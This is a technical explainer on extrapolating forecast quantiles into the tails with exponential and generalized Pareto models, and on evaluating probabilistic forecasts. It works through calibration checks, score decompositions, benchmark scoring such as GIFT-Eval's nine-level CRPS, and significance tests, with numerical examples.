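If a forecaster publishes quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9, as Toto 2.0 does, a user knows only that the 0.99-quantile is no lower than the 0.9-quantile. Some decisions depend on much higher levels. For example, if flood protection costs one ten-thousandth of the damage it prevents, the best height to protect against is the 0.9999-quantile of the water level. A full quantile function gives a value at that level, but where data are scarce, the value comes mostly from an assumption about the tail.

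### Splines imply a largest outcome

A spline defined for levels from 0 to 1 has a finite value at level 1, so the forecast has a largest possible outcome. The three-piece spline in the previous section ended at 1,020 MWh for the hot evening. Under the true normal distribution, demand exceeds 1,020 MWh on about one such evening in 122. A supplier who relied on the spline would never buy more than 1,020 MWh, however high the emergency price.

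Adding knots near level 1 lets the spline bend upwards more steeply, but the end point stays finite. Training on the CRPS also penalizes a misplaced end point only slightly. For a correct normal forecast, the levels above 0.99 account for only 0.05% of the expected CRPS.

A finite end point is reasonable when the outcome has a real limit, such as the capacity of a solar plant. Otherwise the forecaster can keep the spline for the body of the distribution and attach a tail with no upper limit.

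### The exponential rule

Park and colleagues attach exponential tails to their incremental quantile functions. Above the highest fitted level p_K, the quantile function follows the exponential curve through the two highest fitted quantiles:

Q(p) = Q(p_K₋₁) + s ln((1 − p_K₋₁)/(1 − p)),

where s is the gap between those two quantiles divided by ln((1 − p_K₋₁)/(1 − p_K)).

Suppose a shop's forecast of daily sales has quantiles 10, 14 and 20 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Then s = 6/ln 5 = 3.73, and the 0.99-quantile is

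14 + 3.73 × ln 50 = 28.6.

Each tenfold fall in the probability of exceedance adds another 8.6 to the quantile, so the 0.999-quantile is 37.2. For the lower tail, the same method uses the two lowest quantiles and gives 4.3 at level 0.01 but −1.4 at level 0.001, which is impossible for sales. Park and colleagues suggest building in prior knowledge, for example that counts can't be negative.

The rule is more accurate when the fitted levels are far into the tail. On the hot evening, the exponential curve through the median and the 0.9-quantile gives 1,056 MWh at level 0.99, where the true value is 1,016. The curve through the 0.9- and 0.99-quantiles gives 1,032 MWh at level 0.995, where the true value is 1,029.

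Park and colleagues fitted levels up to 0.99 and scored the forecasts at 0.995. On weekly series from the M4 competition, their incremental spline and the plain spline had almost the same pinball loss at the median (0.084 and 0.085) and the same loss at level 0.9 (0.063). At level 0.995, the incremental spline's loss was 0.012 and the plain spline's was 0.022. Since the two were about equally accurate at the lower levels, the difference probably comes from the tail, though the extrapolation is short.

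### The generalized Pareto distribution

The exponential distribution is one member of a family that statisticians use for tails, the generalized Pareto distribution. If the outcome exceeds a threshold u, the probability that it also exceeds a higher value y is

P(Y > y | Y > u) = (1 + γ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ is a positive scale and γ is the shape parameter. If u is the quantile at level p₀, the quantiles above it are

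Q(p) = u + (σ/γ)[((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))^γ − 1].

At γ = 0 this becomes the exponential rule, u + σ ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). A positive γ gives a heavy tail, in which each tenfold fall in the probability of exceedance adds more to the quantile than the last. If γ is negative, the largest possible outcome is u − σ/γ.

This family is used because of what *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) calls the Pickands–de Haan–Balkema theorem. Under mild conditions, the rescaled distribution of the exceedances approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and no other non-degenerate limit is possible.

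To see how much the shape matters, take the shop's median as the threshold and choose σ so that the curve still passes through 20 at level 0.9. With γ = 0.5, σ/γ is 6/(√5 − 1) = 4.85, and the 0.99-quantile is

14 + 4.85 × (√50 − 1) = 43.5.

The table compares this with other tails. All of them agree with the three known quantiles.

| Upper tail | 0.99-quantile | 0.999-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (γ = −1) | 21.4 | 21.5 |
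| Normal | 24.9 | 28.5 |
| Exponential (γ = 0) | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Pareto, γ = 0.2 | 32.8 | 53.0 |
| Pareto, γ = 0.5 | 43.5 | 117.7 |

The forecaster can't tell from the three quantiles which row is right. Two upper quantiles determine the scale of the tail if its shape is known, but estimating the shape takes a third. For example, the quantiles at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 are exceeded with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, each a fifth of the one before. Under a generalized Pareto tail, the gap between the last two quantiles is then 5^γ times the gap between the first two. If the quantiles are 14, 20 and 26, both gaps are 6 and γ is 0. If the 0.98-quantile is 33.4 instead, γ is 0.5. Estimating it as 28 instead of 26 would give a γ of 0.18, so a fairly small error in this quantile changes the extrapolation a good deal.

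An older rule for heavy tails, which Weissman published in 1978, needs only two quantiles. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give it as

Q(p) = Q(p₀)((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))^γ.

For the shop, the quantiles 14 and 20 imply γ = 0.22 and a 0.99-quantile of 33.3. But adding a constant to demand does not raise the rule's estimate by the same amount. If the shop also had a standing order of 100 units a day, the quantiles would be 114 and 120, and the rule would give 129.1 instead of 33.3 + 100 = 133.3.

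### How few observations inform an extreme level

Among n observations, about n(1 − p) lie above the true p-quantile. In a thousand evenings, about 100 observations lie above the 0.9-quantile, ten above the 0.99-quantile and one above the 0.999-quantile. When the quantile depends on inputs, the forecaster also has to learn how it changes with them, and few of the observations above it will have similar inputs.

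The pinball loss can't make up for this. With 1,000 observations, no inputs and a level p above 0.999, its slope (the share of observations at or below the forecast, minus p) stays negative until the forecast reaches the largest observation. The fitted quantiles at levels 0.9995 and 0.9999 therefore both equal the largest observation.

*Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) shows the resulting bias by averaging over 100 simulated samples of this size. Above level 0.999, the ordinary estimates are well below the true quantiles. Fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the top 10% of each sample removes the bias.

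Fitting a tail distribution to the exceedances still leaves the extreme quantiles uncertain. With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape γ is about (1 + γ)/√k, or 0.1 for 100 exceedances of an exponential tail, where γ = 0. The estimate will then usually lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the threshold is the shop's 0.9-quantile of 20 and the true scale σ is 3.73, the estimated 0.999-quantile will range from 34 to 44 over that interval, and the 0.9999-quantile from 37 to 66. These ranges hold σ(1 + γ) fixed, because its estimate is nearly uncorrelated with that of γ.

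### Fitting a moderate level first

Extreme-value quantile regression combines an ordinary quantile regression with a model of the tail:

1. Choose a moderate level p₀, such as 0.8, and fit the quantile Q(p₀|x) by any of the usual methods.
2. For each observation above its fitted quantile, compute the exceedance y − Q(p₀|x).
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances by maximum likelihood, letting σ and perhaps γ depend on the inputs.
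4. Put Q(p₀|x), σ(x) and γ(x) into the quantile formula to get any level above p₀.

All the exceedances, including many far below the extreme quantiles, help to determine those quantiles. The quantiles above p₀ can't cross, because the formula increases with p whenever σ is positive. The forecaster still needs another model for the rest of the distribution.

The first step should predict each observation's threshold using a model fitted without that observation. Otherwise, a flexible model may overfit and make the exceedances too small.

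The choice of p₀ is a compromise between bias and noise. Exceedances of a normal distribution approach the exponential shape only slowly as the threshold rises. Suppose the supplier assumes γ = 0 for the hot evening and knows the average exceedance exactly. The estimated 0.9999-quantile is then 42 MWh too high with a threshold at level 0.9. Raising the threshold to level 0.99 reduces the error to 8 MWh but leaves a tenth as many exceedances for estimating σ. Pasche and Engelke point out that the losses at two thresholds aren't comparable, because each threshold selects different data. Forecasters usually look for a range of thresholds over which the estimates are stable.

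Recent methods differ mainly in how they let the tail depend on the inputs. Earlier work mostly used linear or additive functions. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) uses a forest to measure how similar each past observation is to the current case, then gives similar observations more weight in the likelihood. One of its illustrations has a moderate level of 0.8 and a target level of 0.9995, which is 1 − 1/n for sample size n, so on average one observation exceeds the target quantile. Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2026), in *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression*, also use forest weights but model the largest outcome in each block of data instead of the exceedances. The limiting distribution for these maxima is the generalized extreme value distribution, which has the same shape parameter as the limiting distribution for exceedances.

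### Flood forecasts for the river Aare

Pasche and Engelke use neural networks for both steps and apply them to the daily flow of the Aare at Bern. Their data cover 31,046 days from 1930 to 2014. The inputs are the previous ten days of flow at Bern, flow at a station upstream and rainfall at six sites. One recurrent network predicts the 0.8-quantile of the next day's flow. A second takes the same inputs and the fitted 0.8-quantiles, and outputs the scale and shape of the tail. It keeps the shape within a set range, for example −0.5 to 0.7, to prevent absurd values during training.

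They fitted the model on the first 10,349 days, up to 1958, and tested it on the remaining 20,697 days without updating it. The Swiss authorities use the 100-year level, which a river should exceed once in 100 years on average. For daily flows this is roughly the 0.99997-quantile, so a training period of this length should contain only 0.3 exceedances on average.

As an example, Pasche and Engelke consider issuing a warning whenever the forecast probability of exceeding the 100-year level the next day is at least about 0.3%, which is 100 times its long-run value. The flow exceeded the level in four episodes during the test period, and the rule would have given a warning before each one. On the day before the flood of August 2005 reached the level, the forecast probability was about 2.5%, or 920 times the long-run value.

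The rule would have given 1.3 warnings a year, or about 74 over the test period, so roughly 70 would have been false alarms. That may be acceptable when missing a flood would do great harm. However, four episodes are too few to establish how reliable the warnings are, and the factor of 100 is only an illustration. The forecasts were also exceeded slightly more often than they should have been. Pasche and Engelke suggest that their method can compete with the hydrological model in use in 2005, which underestimated the flood, but the exact forecasts from that time are no longer available for comparison.

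Simulated data allow a more direct test because the true quantiles are known. Pasche and Engelke generated 7,000 days of a series whose spread depended on the previous five days, and gave the main competing methods the same fitted 0.8-quantiles. The methods were equally accurate at level 0.8, but their errors diverged at higher levels, where the recurrent network had the lowest error. Its best version used one shape parameter for all inputs, which was correct because every conditional distribution had a limiting shape of 0.

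### Splines and Pareto tails for electricity prices

Peng and colleagues keep the fitting problem convex by using generalized Pareto functions with fixed shapes. They apply the method to US electricity prices from 2001 to 2024, without input variables. Stony Brook University's case study page, *Mixture Quantile Estimation via Constrained Linear Regression*, lists 79,651 prices and 19 basis functions.

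The basis contains I-splines, which provide flexibility in the body of the distribution, as well as the normal quantile function, four Student-t quantile functions and five generalized Pareto functions with shapes −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The Pareto functions are zero up to level 0.95 and increase beyond that level. Peng and colleagues fit nonnegative weights by minimizing the distance between the model's quantiles and the sample quantiles, with penalties on the weights.

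They compared the model with a mixture of ten normal densities and with a single generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the top 5% of prices. The table gives average held-out errors from five-fold cross-validation, in the same units as the prices.

| Error | Splines and Pareto tails | Normal mixture | Pareto tail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error above level 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
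| Mean absolute error above level 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.99 | 1.04 |
| Error of the 0.95-quantile | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Error of the 0.99-quantile | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Error of the mean price above the 0.99-quantile | 0.71 | 2.49 | 0.52 |

In the far tail, the combined model was much more accurate than the normal mixture and about as accurate as the Pareto tail alone, so most of the improvement over the mixture probably comes from the Pareto tails. The combined model took 0.002 seconds to fit, compared with 13 seconds for the mixture. Unlike the Pareto tail alone, it provides a single quantile function for all levels.

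Its worst result relative to the others is at level 0.95, where the Pareto functions start. Peng and colleagues observe a sharp drop in the fitted density there, like the one that the exponential tail function T(p) caused at level 0.75. On held-out data, the normal mixture had a larger mean absolute error over the whole distribution, 0.087 against 0.074, although Peng and colleagues write that its error was smaller. The mixture had a slightly higher likelihood.

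This experiment tests how well the model fits a tail with plenty of data. About 800 prices lie above the 0.99-quantile, so the comparison provides little evidence about extrapolation beyond the largest observation. The data also include more than nine prices per day, presumably from different markets, and a single shortage could have produced many of the highest ones.

Extrapolating from such a model is risky because the heaviest tail with a positive weight eventually dominates. Above level 0.95, the Pareto function with shape 1 is 0.05/(1 − p) − 1. With a weight of 0.1, it adds only 0.4 to the 0.99-quantile, which might be hard to detect in the data, but about 50 to the 0.9999-quantile.

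### Tails with an infinite mean

A generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of 1 or more has an infinite mean. Peng and colleagues also include the Student-t quantile function with one degree of freedom, which has an infinite mean over its upper tail. If either had a positive weight, the model's mean price above the 0.99-quantile would be infinite. The finite errors they report imply that these weights were zero or that the calculation stopped at a quantile level below 1.

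The CRPS is undefined for such forecasts under its usual formula,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. With an infinite mean, both terms are infinite and their difference has no value. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) states that the CRPS does not exist for extreme value distributions with a shape of 1 or more, and the software described in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) accepts only shapes below 1.

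For a single outcome, the integral of the pinball loss over levels is finite for any γ below 2, because at high levels the loss is about (1 − p)Q(p), which scales like (1 − p)^(1 − γ). But if the outcomes have an infinite mean, the expected CRPS is infinite for every forecast, including the correct one, so it can't rank the forecasts. A forecaster who fits by CRPS should therefore keep γ below 1, as the flood model does with its range of −0.5 to 0.7.

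## Judging forecast distributions and sets of quantiles

A forecaster observes only one value of each day's demand, not its true distribution, so judging forecast distributions takes many forecasts and their outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters aim for the sharpest forecasts that are calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts.

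Calibration is easy to achieve without sharpness. If a supplier issues the same distribution every evening, based on past demand across all evenings, its forecasts will be calibrated as long as the climate and the customers don't change. But the distribution ignores the temperature, so it is far too wide on any particular evening.

### Coverage and the probability integral transform

The simplest check of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that lie at or below a forecast quantile or inside a forecast interval. About 90% of outcomes should lie at or below the 0.9-quantiles. With 1,000 independent evenings, the observed share has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so 89% would be unremarkable, but 86% would be a clear sign of miscalibration.

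Coverage at one level is a poor guide to coverage at others. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery checked 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. One method used an autoregressive model with normal distributions. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, so its quartiles were too far apart.

The probability integral transform (PIT) is used to check a forecast distribution at all levels at once. It is F(y), the level at which the outcome y falls in the forecast distribution F. If the forecast for the hot evening in the electricity example is normal with mean 900 MWh and standard deviation 50 MWh, and demand turns out to be 964 MWh, the PIT is about 0.9. For a correct continuous forecast, the PIT is at most p exactly when the outcome is at most Q(p), which happens with probability p. The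 PIT values should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which forecasters check with a histogram.

The shape of an uneven histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. A U shape usually means they are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in their tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. A forecaster with only nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, can count how many outcomes fall into each of the ten intervals they form, which should hold 10% each. If a shop sells none of a product on 40% of days, a correct forecast has F(0) = 0.4, and the PIT would pile up at that value. The standard remedy, used in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021), is to draw the PIT at random between 0 and 0.4 on days with no sales.

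### Calibrated on average and wrong every time

A histogram can be flat even when the forecasts are wrong. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin before each hot evening. On heads, the forecast is an equal blend of the true distribution and a normal distribution centred 50 MWh too high. On tails, the normal distribution is centred 50 MWh too low instead.

The forecast's 0.9-quantile is then 997 MWh on heads and 947 MWh on tails, while the true 0.9-quantile is 964 MWh. Demand is at or below the forecast quantile with probability 97.4% on heads and 82.6% on tails, which averages exactly 90%. The errors cancel in the same way at every level, so the PIT histogram is flat even though every forecast is wrong.

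This is a version of the "unfocused" forecaster that Gneiting and colleagues included in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ. The climatological forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. A fourth forecaster, taken from the meteorologist Hamill, picks at random among a forecast that is too high, one too low and one too wide. All four had PIT histograms that looked flat.

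| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Ranking the forecasters by width gives the correct order here, but choosing the narrowest of several forecasts with flat histograms can go wrong in other cases. Gneiting and colleagues give a construction that applies, for example, to evenings when the standard deviation of demand alternates between 40 and 10 MWh. Forecasts with standard deviations of 31.6 MWh on the volatile evenings and 15.8 MWh on the calm ones, and with suitable shapes, have a flat PIT histogram, although their average variance is 26% below the true one. They are too narrow on the volatile evenings and too wide on the calm ones, and these errors cancel in the histogram. The true distributions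 would still do better under a strictly proper score.

Another check compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. It detects the unfocused forecaster, whose average forecast is too spread out, but not a forecaster who issues a mean of −μ instead of μ, because the high and low forecasts balance over time. Checking coverage would detect the second forecaster, whose 80% intervals would contain only 43% of the outcomes.

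Quantiles in the right order can still have the wrong coverage, as the sorted quartiles in the three-point example do. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 25 MWh for the hot evening has ordered quantiles, but demand exceeds its 0.9-quantile of 932 MWh on 26% of such evenings.

### Quantile reliability diagrams

Grouping the cases by forecast can reveal errors that cancel on average. For each forecast value of the p-quantile, a quantile reliability diagram shows the p-quantile of the outcomes that followed. If the forecasts are calibrated in this stricter sense, the points lie on the diagonal. In the coin example, the forecasts of 947 and 997 MWh were both followed by outcomes with a 0.9-quantile of 964 MWh. The diagram is flat because the difference between the two forecasts contains no information about the outcomes.

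With real data, nearly every forecast value occurs only once, so some smoothing is necessary. Gneiting and Resin assume that a higher forecast should never go with a lower quantile of the outcomes, and they apply isotonic regression:

1. Sort the cases by forecast value and treat each outcome as a group of its own.
2. If the p-quantile of one group is higher than that of the next group, merge the two groups and compute the p-quantile of the merged group.
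3. Repeat until the quantiles never decrease from one group to the next.

The result has the smallest total pinball loss of all nondecreasing functions of the forecast, and the analyst doesn't have to choose group sizes. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) object that the method tends to overfit and that its large-sample behaviour is unclear for time series. They instead fit a straight line, a + bq, by quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts q. For calibrated forecasts, a is 0 and b is 1, which is easy to test. But a straight line can miss nonlinear errors, such as forecasts that are too low at both ends of their range.

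A diagram for one level still mixes all inputs that lead to the same forecast value. If 30°C on a weekday and 27°C on a holiday both give a 0.9-quantile of 964 MWh, the forecast may be too high in one case and too low in the other. A supplier who needs the right probability on holidays has to check holidays separately.

### Splitting a score into three parts

Recalibrated forecasts also make it possible to split an average score into parts. Let S be the average score of the original forecasts, and let S_rc be the score after replacing each forecast with its recalibrated value from the diagram. Let S₀ be the score of the best constant forecast, which for a quantile is the p-quantile of all the outcomes. Gneiting and Resin define

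miscalibration = S − S_rc, discrimination = S₀ − S_rc, uncertainty = S₀,

so that

S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is the gain from distinguishing high outcomes from low ones, and uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. If the score is proper for the quantile, miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative in the population. With isotonic recalibration, they can't be negative in the sample either.

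In this example, half of a supplier's evenings are hot, with a mean of 900 MWh and a standard deviation of 50, and half are mild, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the expected pinball loss at level 0.9, in MWh, for three forecasts.

| Forecast on hot and mild evenings | Coverage | Loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 964 and 726 (true quantiles) | 90% | 6.14 | 0 | 10.86 | 17.00 |
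| 974 and 736 | 94.7% | 6.40 | 0.26 | 10.86 | 17.00 |
| 942 on every evening | 90% | 17.00 | 0 | 0 | 17.00 |

With enough data, the forecasts that are 10 MWh too high would fail a coverage test and the constant forecast would pass it, even though the constant forecast has almost three times the loss.

Dimitriadis and Puke find the same pattern in bank regulation, where supervisors check forecasts of the 0.01-quantile of daily returns. They compared three models using futures on the S&P 500 share index from 2008 to 2021. HAR uses price movements within each day, GARCH uses daily returns, and historical simulation takes the 0.01-quantile of daily returns over the previous 250 trading days.

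| Model | p-value of calibration test | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The calibration test rejects the two models with the best scores and accepts the one with the worst. Historical simulation reacts slowly when a crisis begins, as its low discrimination suggests. A regulator who relied only on calibration tests would therefore give banks a reason to use the least informative model. HAR's miscalibration is also easier to fix than low discrimination, since a recalibration line fitted to past forecasts could remove much of the miscalibration.

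### From one interval to the CRPS

Forecasters often publish central intervals, such as the 80% interval from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile. Let l and u be the ends of an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome from the interval),

where the distance is zero for an outcome inside. The score therefore charges for width and adds a penalty for each miss. For the hot evening, the 80% interval runs from 836 to 964 MWh. If demand is 990, the score is 128 + 10 × 26 = 388.

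Multiplying the interval score by α/2 gives the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends. In the example, this sum is 38.8, with 15.4 from level 0.1 and 23.4 from level 0.9.

The weighted interval score combines several intervals and the median. Duchemin and Obozinski (2025), in *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts*, write it as twice the average pinball loss over all its quantiles. With quantile levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, it covers the median and the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. The score approaches the CRPS as the forecaster adds evenly spaced levels.

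### What nine levels leave out

With only nine levels, the approximation is rough. If the forecast is the standard normal distribution and the outcome is 0, the closed formula from the first section gives a CRPS of

2φ(0) − 1/√π = 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234.

On the grid, the pinball losses at levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are 0.128, 0.168, 0.157 and 0.101. The loss at the median is zero, and the upper levels mirror the lower ones. The nine losses add up to 1.110, and twice their average is 0.247, which is 5.6% too high. The grid leaves out the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9, where the losses are smaller on average. With the 99 percentiles, the result is 0.236.

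For outcomes drawn from the forecast distribution itself, the nine-level score averages 0.617 and the CRPS averages 0.564. This 9% error does no harm when it is the same for every competing forecast. The more serious problem is that the nine-level score doesn't depend on the forecast's tails at all.

A forecast without tails can have the same quantiles as the true forecast for the hot evening from level 0.1 to level 0.9. It moves all the true forecast's probability above 964 MWh to exactly 964 MWh, and all that below 836 MWh to exactly 836 MWh. Because the two forecasts agree at all nine levels, they always get the same nine-level score. But the forecast without tails gives zero probability to demand above 964 MWh, which occurs on one hot evening in ten.

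The exact CRPS distinguishes the two only slightly. Its expected value rises by 0.9%, from 28.2 to 28.5 MWh. A finer grid therefore makes the score more accurate, but forecasts with good tails still score only slightly better than those with poor tails.

### How current benchmarks score quantiles

GIFT-Eval, the benchmark on which Toto 2.0 led the other foundation models, scores forecasts at these nine levels. *t₀* (2026), a paper on another time-series foundation model, describes the calculation. For each level, GIFT-Eval sums twice the pinball loss over all series and time steps in a dataset and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. It reports the average of the nine results as the CRPS. *Zeus* (2026) gives the same formula for any list of levels, and divides the result by the score of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season.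 The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length.

Because the losses are summed before the division, a product that sells 1,000 units a day counts far more within its dataset than one that sells ten. The geometric mean gives all 97 combinations equal weight, so halving the score on one lowers the overall score by 0.7%.

GIFT-Eval also ranks the models on each combination and averages the ranks, which can give a different order. On sales data in *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a network called TFT had the best CRPS ratio, 0.364, but an average rank of 8.00. The foundation model TimesFM had a ratio of 0.365 and the best average rank, 2.75. An average rank also depends on which other models are included, and it counts a tiny lead as much as a large one.

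Toto 2.0's training loss uses exactly the nine quantile levels that GIFT-Eval scores. This can give Toto 2.0 an advantage only when models are imperfect and have to trade errors at some levels against errors at others. The pinball loss is proper at each level, so a model that returned the true quantiles would score at least as well as Toto 2.0 on average, regardless of its training.

The size of that advantage may be small. In the earlier example of a normal distribution fitted to logistic outcomes, the best standard deviation is 1.67 for the nine-level loss, 1.70 for the CRPS and 1.81 for maximum likelihood. On the nine-level score, the CRPS fit is less than 0.01% worse than the nine-level fit, and the likelihood fit is 0.13% worse. A neural network has many more ways to trade accuracy at one level for accuracy at another, so this example doesn't settle whether the advantage is also small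 for networks. A direct test would train the same network once on the nine levels and once on levels drawn at random, then score both versions on several grids of levels.

Khwaja and colleagues also selected Toto 2.0's architecture, data mixture and optimizer settings by their scores on GIFT-Eval's validation data. This selection probably matters more than the choice of quantile levels. The model led on TIME and on BOOM, a benchmark of software monitoring data, too. They don't list the levels when they describe the CRPS on these two benchmarks, so it's unclear from those results whether the lead extends to the tails.

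The grid more clearly affects what developers have reason to build, because the accuracy of a model's 0.99-quantile doesn't change its GIFT-Eval score. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, give the example of a risk manager who needs the 0.01- or 0.99-quantile.

### Scoring the tails

Judging forecasts of extreme demand only on the days when demand was extreme rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Suppose that a rival forecast for every hot evening is centred on 1,000 MWh instead of 900, with the same standard deviation of 50. On an evening when demand reaches 1,020 MWh, the CRPS is 92 for the true forecast and 15 for the rival. Anyone who looked only at the evenings above 1,000 MWh, about one in 44, would choose the rival, even though its average CRPS over all hot evenings is 77, compared with 28 for the true forecast.

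A proper score guarantees that the true distribution does best on average over all outcomes. This guarantee fails when cases are selected by their outcomes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Selecting cases by information available beforehand, such as a temperature forecast above 30°C, doesn't cause this problem.

A tail-weighted score keeps all the cases and changes the weight of different parts of the distribution. One version puts a nonnegative weight w(z) on each threshold in the CRPS:

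∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz.

The squared error at each threshold is a proper score for the probability that demand is at or below that threshold, so the weighted integral is also proper if the analyst fixes the weights in advance. With a weight of 1 above 1,000 MWh and 0 below, the expected score over all hot evenings is 0.4 for the true forecast and 5.9 for the rival. Evenings with ordinary demand now worsen the rival's score because it assigned a probability of one half to demand above 1,000 MWh.

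The other version puts weights on the quantile levels, as in the fitting objective of Peng and Uryasev. It suits a shop that stocks up to the 0.95-quantile, which cares about high levels every day, even when the quantile itself is low. The first version suits a network operator whose cables overheat above 1,000 MWh, because that threshold matters every evening.

Neither version counts errors where the weight is zero, so a forecast can score well even if it is useless outside the tail. Both are also noisy. In 1,000 hot evenings, demand exceeds 1,000 MWh only about 23 times, and those few evenings largely determine which of two good upper-tail forecasts scores better.

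### Testing whether a difference is more than noise

A lower average score on one set of data may be luck. The usual test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, works with the difference between the two forecasts' scores at each time. Let d̄ be the average of n such differences. The test statistic is

d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_L),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart. If the two forecasts are equally good on average, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

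The covariances matter because forecasts made close together can share errors. For example, two-hour-ahead forecasts made at 3 and 4 p.m. both miss an unexpected change in the wind between 4 and 5 p.m. Gneiting and colleagues note that for ideal forecasts k steps ahead, PIT values k or more steps apart are independent, which suggests including k − 1 covariances. Real forecasts can stay too high for weeks, so including more is often safer.

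For example, suppose that two forecasts differ by 0.5 MWh on average over 400 evenings, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 MWh. If the evenings are independent, the standard error is 0.25 and the statistic is 2.0. But if the correlation between differences is 0.5 from one evening to the next and halves with each further evening, V is three times as large and the statistic falls to 1.15, which could easily arise by chance.

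An analyst should also account for dependence between series. A heatwave or a holiday affects thousands of products on the same day, so the analyst should average the score differences over products and then test the daily averages. GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations come from only 23 datasets, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence for any ranking.

In the comparison of bank risk models, HAR was significantly better than historical simulation at the 1% level, but the test showed no significant difference between HAR and GARCH. Dimitriadis and Puke extend the test to parts of the score, including calibration and discrimination. In surveys about US inflation, professional forecasters score better than consumers, but the difference is usually not significant. Under the new test, the professionals discriminate significantly better, while the two groups are similarly calibrated.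 A difference in one part can be easier to detect because it doesn't include the noise of the other.

Testing calibration separately at many quantile levels makes false rejections more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail at least one 37% of the time. Quantile forecasts at neighbouring levels tend to fail together, so the true figure is lower but hard to work out. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, therefore test several quantile levels and forecast horizons jointly.

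### Equal scores and unequal profits

All these scores evaluate one forecast at a time, but some users act on a sequence of forecasts for the same day. Van Belle and colleagues built their newsvendor simulation to show what acting on such a sequence can cost. The newsvendor orders stock three periods ahead and can revise the order twice. At the first revision, extra units cost 20% to 30% more, and cancelling a unit costs 30% to 50% of its price. The surcharge and the cancellation fee both double at the second revision.

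Two forecasters, one stable and one unstable, supply the demand forecasts. Each forecast is an equal blend of the true distribution and a biased one, much like the unfocused forecaster's. The bias shifts the blend's mean from the true mean by 4 units three periods ahead, 2 units two periods ahead and 1 unit one period ahead. The stable forecaster's errors keep the same sign, for instance +4, +2 and +1. The unstable forecaster's errors alternate in sign, as in +4, −2 and +1. The next table shows averages over 10,000 selling periods, with the change between successive forecasts measured by the Wasserstein distance.

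| Periods ahead | CRPS, stable | CRPS, unstable | Change since last forecast, stable | Change since last forecast, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.91 | 2.91 | | |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The CRPS can't distinguish between the two forecasters, although one changes its forecasts three times as much as the other. If the newsvendor orders the most profitable quantile at each step, the average profit at a selling price of 10 is 163.81 with the stable forecasts and 162.46 with the unstable ones, a difference of 0.8%. At a selling price of 5, the difference is 2.1%. A more cautious newsvendor, who orders the median until the final revision, earns 1.2% more with the stable forecasts at a price of 10 and 3.5% more at a price of 5. The stable forecasts gave the higher profit in 76% to 81% of the selling periods.

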